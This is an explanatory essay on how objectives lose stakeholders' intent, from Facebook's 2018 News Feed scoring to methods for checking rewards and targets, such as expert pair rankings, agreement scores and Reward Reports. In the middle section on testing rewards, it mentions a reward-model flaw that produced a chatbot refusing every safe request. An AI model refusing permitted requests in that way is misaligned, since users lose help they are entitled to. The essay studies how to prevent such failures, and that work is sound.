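In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a change to the News Feed, the ranked list of posts that users see first. Fortune (2018) reported that product teams' goal would change from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions". Zuckerberg cited research on well-being to justify the change, arguing in a passage quoted by GBH (2018) that people can feel more connected and less lonely when they use social media to connect with people they care about.

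Facebook's engineers could not rank posts by how connected people would feel, so they planned to predict which posts users would want to discuss with their friends. Mosseri (2018), who ran the News Feed, described this change in *Bringing People Closer Together* and gave the examples of a friend asking for advice and a news article or video "prompting lots of discussion". Facebook already ranked posts partly by how many people reacted to, commented on or shared them. It would now also favor posts from friends and family over those from publishers and businesses.

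Answering a friend's request for advice fits the research that Zuckerberg cited, but a news video can prompt lots of discussion because strangers are insulting each other under it. Mosseri did exclude one kind of worthless interaction by promising to demote "engagement-bait", posts that goad people into commenting. But when he explained which posts from businesses and public figures would do well, he relied on quantity, pointing out that live videos get six times as many interactions as other videos.

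Internal documents described by the *Wall Street Journal* in September 2021 showed how Facebook scored interactions with posts. A like was worth one point, a reaction such as a heart or an angry face was worth five, and a substantial comment was worth 30. Facebook then adjusted the points for how closely the people interacting were connected. Before that adjustment, a photo with 200 likes would earn 200 points, while a political post with ten substantial, angry comments would earn 300. The formula did not measure whether an interaction left people feeling better.

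According to the newspaper, the system rewarded the interactions it was designed to count, and some publishers and political parties learned to provoke them. Parties in Europe told Facebook that they had shifted toward attacking opponents because such posts now did better. Facebook's researchers warned that the change was having unhealthy effects on political and news content, and that misinformation and angry material were especially common among reshared posts.

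The researchers proposed removing the extra weight that the ranking gave to posts likely to set off long chains of resharing. Facebook did this for political and health content in the spring of 2020. When staff proposed extending the change to other subjects, Zuckerberg reportedly did not want to if it would significantly reduce the company's measure of meaningful social interactions. In August 2021, Facebook said it would expand tests that put less weight on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

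The company rejected the newspaper's interpretation, saying that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, which had been growing in some countries long before Facebook existed. That is a fair objection to blaming Facebook for polarization in general, and the documents don't show how much of the anger the new ranking caused. But the reply doesn't address the narrower charge that the ranking favored interactions unlike the ones Zuckerberg had promised.

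Zuckerberg also argued in October 2021 that a company interested only in profit would not have made the change, because Facebook knew people would spend less time on the site. The original announcement supports part of this. According to ABC News' report *Facebook*, Zuckerberg expected time on the site to fall in the short term but thought the change would be better for users and the business in the long term. So the change had both commercial and social aims from the start. According to the internal documents, employees were also worried that comments and other interactions had been declining in 2017. An objective that counted interactions could reverse that decline whether or not it improved anyone's well-being.

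At the launch, the intent may simply have been lost when someone replaced "meaningful" with a weighted count. The 2020 decision looks more like a choice between competing aims, because researchers had by then told the company's leaders about the harm. That isn't conclusive evidence, though. Facebook had named its measure "meaningful social interactions", after the aim, so an executive who refused to let the number fall could sincerely have believed that this protected users' relationships.

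For the launch, the question could be settled by checking whether any of the tests Facebook used to set the points asked people if their interactions had been worthwhile. For 2020, it could be settled by the material that staff showed Zuckerberg. If that material contained separate evidence that users would be better off with less resharing, and Zuckerberg still put the interaction count first, the company had chosen between its aims. If the interaction count was the only measure of users' benefit in the material, the proposal would have looked harmful to users.

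## Checks that catch or reduce the loss

The hospitals, NHS Blood and Transplant and Facebook learned what their objectives favored only once the systems were in use. Most such gaps would take less work to find earlier, at the hand-off where they arise. Several checks are meant to catch them there, though some have much stronger evidence than others.

| Check | Hand-off it covers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
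| Show stakeholders sample outputs | Intent to written request | Observed projects and one large experiment |
| Compare candidate target variables | Request to target variable | One experiment with students |
| Have experts rank outputs, then score them with the reward | Definition and labels to training objective | One developer's use of a similar test |
| Calculate how well a reward agrees with a ranking | The same | Two experiments with 11 people each |
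| Adapt a social-science scale | Request to definition and labels | Comparison with human ratings, then experiments on users |
| Record each change and the reason for it | All of them | Worked examples, a standard and a future legal duty |

### Sample outputs before there is a model

The simplest check is to show people some outputs and ask which they would accept. Somebody can write the outputs by hand, so the check doesn't require a model. For the router chatbot, an engineer could write two answers about resetting the router, one with a warning and one without, and ask the support team to choose. The team picks the one with the warning and explains that customers otherwise lose their password. The engineer writes down "warn about side effects" and tries that rule on another pair, in which one answer warns that a light will blink. The team finds this warning pointless, so the engineer narrows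 the rule to "warn before any step that erases something or cuts the connection," which a labeler could apply.

Showing stakeholders examples can bring out both tacit and emergent requirements. The clinicians who drafted rules for OpenAI offered more of their expertise after reading example conversations, and the vet who helped define animal diseases needed to see mislabeled animals to say what was missing. Neither project had a comparison group that worked without examples, so it's unclear how much the examples added.

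In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) tested handmade outputs on a much larger scale. They wanted a social media feed that would make American partisans less hostile to the other party. Before automating anything, they rated political posts by hand and ran an experiment with 1,380 Democrats and Republicans, most of whom saw one of six differently arranged feeds. People whose feed put content warnings on divisive posts felt a greater threat to their freedom of speech than people who saw other feeds, and their hostility was not significantly lower than with a feed ranked by engagement. Moving the divisive posts down the feed did reduce hostility, and the researchers then automated that version. If they had started by automating the warnings, they would have learned this later and at greater expense.

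Examples can also anchor what people ask for next, as when a Brazilian ministry's approval of one prototype set the standard for later models. Asking people what they want before showing them any examples at least records their first answer, and showing them several very different outputs makes any one of them less likely to become the standard. The check also depends on who reviews the examples. A support team can say which answers it would give but may not know which ones customers fail to understand.

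### Comparing candidate targets

For a predictive model, the equivalent check is to try several target variables before choosing one. *Measurement as Bricolage* identifies only two systems designed for constructing a target. Most other toolkits help only after someone has chosen one.

Guo and colleagues built a tool for this comparison and used it in their experiment with students. One version ranked the candidates by relevance to the goal, and another ranked them by the share of affected students that a model identified. A third version gave priority to candidates that no other candidate beat on both measures.

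Suppose target A has a relevance of 0.6 and its model finds 62% of affected students, B has 0.5 and 70%, and C has 0.45 and 65%. The user can rule out C because B is better on both measures. Neither A nor B is better on both, so the user has to decide how much relevance to give up for better predictions.

Students who used this third version chose targets that performed somewhat worse but were more relevant, by more than one standard deviation, than those chosen without recommendations. They looked at 8.5 different candidates on average instead of 14.8, and 18 of the 24 who tried this version preferred it to the other one they used. The tool changed what students chose, but whether they chose better depends on how much relevance matters compared with performance, which the researchers deliberately left to the students. For one of the two tasks, the researchers reused the other task's data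 with new variable names, so the results can't show that any chosen target would have helped real students.

The tool's relevance score agreed with four student judges about as well as the judges agreed with one another, or better. But the score is based on wording, so it can miss a proxy that sounds right but is wrong. "Cost of medical care" sounds close to "need for medical care", but the wording doesn't reveal the gap in spending on Black patients. A hospital would probably find a table of who would get help under each target, like the one Obermeyer and colleagues made after the fact, more useful than a relevance score.

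Recommendations can anchor people too. Eighteen participants said the rankings or recommendation levels had biased their choices. One found the target he wanted on the fifth page of the list and said that with less patience he would have taken something from the first page.

### Ten pairs of answers

Stakeholders can check a reward without reading its formula or knowing how a reward model works. Experts say which output they prefer in each of several pairs, engineers score the same outputs with the reward, and the two groups discuss the pairs where the scores don't match the experts' preferences. They can do all this before reinforcement learning begins.

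In a hypothetical test, the router company's support team judges ten pairs of answers without seeing the annotation guideline. The engineers then score the same pairs with the reward model that learned to prefer short answers.

| Pairs | Difference between the two answers | Team prefers | Reward prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | One begins by repeating the customer's question | The shorter one | The shorter one |
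| 5–6 | One adds an advertisement | The shorter one | The shorter one |
| 7 | One gives a wrong step | The correct one | The correct one |
| 8–9 | One warns that a reset erases saved settings | The longer one | The shorter one |
| 10 | One warns against unplugging the router during an update | The longer one | The shorter one |

The reward agrees with the team on seven pairs out of ten. All three disagreements involve warnings, so the reward has a consistent fault that more training would make worse. The engineers need to read the pairs as well as count them, because a manager might find 70% agreement acceptable on its own, given that OpenAI's labelers and researchers agreed on only 77% of summaries. After correcting the guideline and retraining the reward model, the engineers should test it on new pairs, because a reward adjusted until it passes these ten may still fail on others.

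The test worked because somebody included pairs about resets and updates. If one customer question in 50 involves a risky step, ten pairs drawn at random from ordinary chats will include no risky steps about 82% of the time. Even a perfect score on ten random pairs proves little, because a reward that ranks a quarter of all pairs differently from the team would still get one about 6% of the time. One way to find informative pairs without knowing the fault in advance is to build two plausible rewards and show the experts pairs that the two score differently.

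OpenAI used a larger test of this kind for its rule-based rewards. Mu and colleagues held out some sets of responses and counted how often the reward scored a flawed response above the ideal one. On requests the chatbot should refuse, the ordinary helpfulness model did not separate good refusals, bad refusals and disallowed content. Adding the rules put the three in the right order and greatly reduced the error rate.

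The same approach could probably have caught the problem with the reward model that produced a chatbot refusing every safe request. That model gave refusals and helpful answers nearly the same scores. The researchers could have looked for this before the training run, using only the reward model and some sample responses.

Their test of the rule-based rewards had a weakness because the correct order did not come from people. A language model wrote each response to fit a given rank, and the researchers checked the results partly with the same grading rules that the reward used. If the grader misunderstood "judgmental", the mistake could affect both the reward and the test, and the error rate would still look low.

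The router company would make the same mistake if it asked the researcher who wrote the guideline to judge the ten pairs, because the researcher would apply the guideline and agree with the reward every time. The people who made the request have to judge the pairs, and they should do so before reading anyone's restatement of it.

Audits of human labels can miss a different problem, because an auditor who reads labels one at a time may find each of them correct and not notice that one kind of example is too rare. Mu and colleagues describe the burden of reviewing a sample of annotators' work every week to find gaps in the instructions and send out corrections. They had to keep explaining what they meant by "diverse" responses, for instance. Yet they discovered the shortage of bad refusals only after reinforcement learning.

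### Measuring agreement with a ranking

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn this comparison into a number that engineers can track while they adjust a reward. They call it the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, a trajectory being one complete run of an agent, and it applies a standard measure of rank agreement, Kendall's tau-b:

$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

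$P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's. The result ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. For the router reward, it is (7 − 3)/10, or 0.4.

Their example is a driving reward that gives 10 points for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that completes nine trips in ten safely and crashes on the tenth averages 4 points, so the reward ranks it above a parked car, while a person would probably rank it below. The safe trip, the parked car, the crash and the car that crashes one time in ten make six pairs. The person and the reward agree on five pairs and disagree on one, so their agreement score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

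The measure is unaffected by some changes that make no difference to what the reward favors, such as multiplying every reward by ten. It is also unaffected by the size of the gap between two scores, which can matter a lot. A reward that puts helpful answers a hundredth of a point above needless refusals would get a perfect score on those pairs, even though a near tie like this caused trouble at OpenAI.

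Muslimani and colleagues tested the measure on 11 people with experience in reinforcement learning, using the food-and-water task at which so many reward designers had failed. Participants received a ranking of 12 runs, with video clips, and chose which of two reward functions fit the ranking better. They picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the functions, and 93% of the time when they also saw each function's agreement score. With a chart showing where the rankings differed, they picked it 95% of the time. Most participants preferred the version with the chart, and one explained that it showed exactly which runs the reward function had ranked wrongly.

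These are large improvements, but the researchers generated the expert's ranking of the runs from the task's own measure of success instead of asking a real expert, and used the same measure to decide which reward was better. The experiment therefore shows that the score helps engineers follow a correct ranking. A real expert may be tired, inconsistent or wrong, and the score would then help engineers reproduce the expert's mistakes.

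A second experiment, in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used the judgments of one of the researchers, who compared 148 pairs of clips from Lunar Lander, a simple spacecraft-landing game. A separate group of 11 practitioners saw 15 of those pairs and set the eight weights of a reward function from scratch. All of them could see how their weights scored every clip, and six also saw the overall agreement score. Agents trained on those six people's rewards touched down on the landing pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. With so few people, the true difference could be much smaller or larger.

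Participants who had the score still changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those without it. Because the work was still slow, the researchers developed a way to train a reward model to maximize agreement directly. In a racing game, models trained this way captured different driving styles more distinctly than models trained with the usual formula for comparisons. A team that uses this method needs new judgments for testing, because the model has been trained to agree with the old ones.

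The Lunar Lander study also assumed that the formula's eight quantities were enough to express the task. If the formula omits something the expert cares about, agreement may stay low whatever weights the engineer tries. Low agreement would be a useful warning, but only if the clips differ in what the formula omits.

The main demand of all these tests is the expert's time. At two minutes a pair, comparing 148 pairs would take nearly five hours, and people with the necessary knowledge usually have other jobs. In the food-and-water study, participants chose in about half the time when they had the score, but the difference was not statistically significant and excludes the time an expert would need to rank the runs. Smaller samples may be enough for simple tasks, where agreement calculated from 12 runs closely matched agreement calculated from 1,200, but 12 conversations can't be expected to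 represent everything customers ask a chatbot.

Experts also disagree with one another, but the measure assumes a single ranking. Suppose two members of the support team differ on two of the ten pairs. A reward that matches the first person's judgments perfectly scores 1.0 against them and 0.6 against the second person's, and no reward can match both. The team should compare its members' judgments with one another before comparing any of them with the reward. Whoever owns the policy should resolve any disagreement, because an engineer who averaged the rankings would settle it without noticing. Muslimani and colleagues leave tasks with several experts to future work.

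### Turning a social-science scale into an objective

Social scientists have already written and tested scales for many abstract qualities, so engineers don't always have to invent their own definitions. Jia and colleagues call an objective built from such a scale a "societal objective function." They built theirs from a political-science measure of anti-democratic attitudes, which has eight parts, including hostility to the other party, support for partisan violence, and distrust.

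The researchers wrote a codebook for rating posts from 1 to 3 on each of the eight parts, which gives a total between 8 and 24, and turned its definitions into instructions for GPT-4. They revised the instructions on 205 posts that people had rated and tested them on another 200. GPT-4's totals had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the human totals, which is high enough to put most of a feed in a similar order.

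The results for the separate parts were less even. Krippendorff's alpha, like Fleiss' kappa, measures agreement after allowing for chance.

| Part of the scale | Posts given the same rating by GPT-4 and people | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | 90.5% | 0.81 |
| Support for partisan violence | 90.0% | 0.73 |
| Biased evaluation of politicized facts | 56.0% | 0.51 |
| Support for undemocratic candidates | 97.5% | 0.32 |

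The last row has the highest raw agreement and the lowest alpha. People gave 99% of the posts the lowest rating on that part, so a program that always answered 1 would have matched their ratings more often than GPT-4 did. The low alpha hardly affected the total because these posts seldom expressed such support, but it could matter much more during a disputed election.

GPT-4 also agreed poorly with people on support for undemocratic practices, possibly because of how its instructions defined the ratings. A post gets a 3 only if it supports such a practice and also contains both partisan name-calling and emotion or exaggeration. It gets a 2 if it has name-calling or exaggeration without any such support, and a 1 if it has none of the three. A calm post urging officials to ignore an election result therefore fits none of the ratings, while a post that insults the other party over road repairs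 gets a 2. People gave almost every post a 1, although insults are not rare in political posts, so they may have rated the concept instead of following the written rule. Comparing GPT-4's ratings with people's showed that there was a problem, but finding a possible cause required reading the rule.

An objective can agree with human raters and still not have the effect its designers want, so Jia and colleagues tested the effect separately. They showed 558 partisans a feed ranked by engagement, by the human ratings or by GPT-4's ratings. Afterward, average hostility to the other party was 74.8 points for the engagement feed, 69.0 for the human ratings and 69.3 for GPT-4's. People spent about the same amount of time on each feed. Facebook could have run a similar experiment to learn whether its points for comments and reactions went to interactions that people found meaningful.

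The experiments give less support to this objective than to the procedure. In the earlier one, showing the newest posts first reduced hostility by 4.8 points compared with the engagement feed, while moving divisive posts down reduced it by 5.0. None of the feeds changed people's support for undemocratic practices, although that is one of the scale's eight parts. Participants saw only political posts, which make up a small share of most real feeds, and the researchers measured immediate reactions. Publishers had no reason to adapt their posts to the new ranking, whereas they did adapt them when Facebook changed its own.

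### Records that connect an objective to a request

People who later want to know why a system behaves as it does need a record of who changed the request, when and why, which a one-time check can't give them. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document that developers would keep up to date for as long as a system is in use. Its six sections cover the system's basic details, what it is meant to optimize, whom it affects, how it works, how its developers tested it, and how they will maintain it.

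Several of the questions address translation directly. Developers list each measure in the reward, why they chose it and where the criteria came from. They also list what they monitor but left out of the reward, and why, and explain how they decided the weights. A changelog records every update and what prompted it. For the router chatbot, an entry might read: "Reward shorter answers. Source: the word 'clear' in the support team's brief. Reason: labelers would interpret 'clear' differently. Approved by support team: no." Any reader would know from the last line to ask the support team.

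Gilbert and colleagues wrote a Reward Report for Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 with its developers, and produced others for a game-playing system, a film recommender and a traffic-control project. These examples show that a team can answer the report's questions, but not that doing so prevents mistakes. The liver score's developers described the five-year cap as a limitation but left out the cap's effect on younger patients, and a Reward Report could have contained the same omission.

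The engineering association IEEE published the IEEE 7000 standard in 2021. Under this standard, a project team asks stakeholders what they value, ranks those values, derives requirements from them and keeps a register linking each requirement to the value behind it. This covers the early hand-offs, where the other checks help least. But following the standard shows only that a company completed the steps. The company could still misunderstand a stakeholder, record the misunderstanding in the register and trace it correctly to the objective.

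Some of this documentation will become compulsory in the European Union. Article 11 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to prepare technical documentation before they put a system on the market and to keep it current. Annex IV lists the contents, which include the main design choices, the reasons for them and "what the system is designed to optimise for".

As of December 2026, this duty does not yet apply. It was due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment postponed it less than a week before that date. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date as December 2, 2027 for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses. According to the National Law Review, these include AI for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Leaseurope's *new application dates high risk ai system rules* gives the date as August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI built into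 other products.

The duty will not cover many of the systems whose objectives lose some of the stakeholder's intent. A chatbot that answers questions about routers, for example, would not normally count as high-risk. Software that ranks job applicants would, so a developer that predicts sales to find "good" staff will have to document that it optimizes for sales and why. The Act doesn't require the developer to publish this documentation or show it to the employer who asked for good staff, but a regulator who reads it could ask the employer whether "good" meant high sales.
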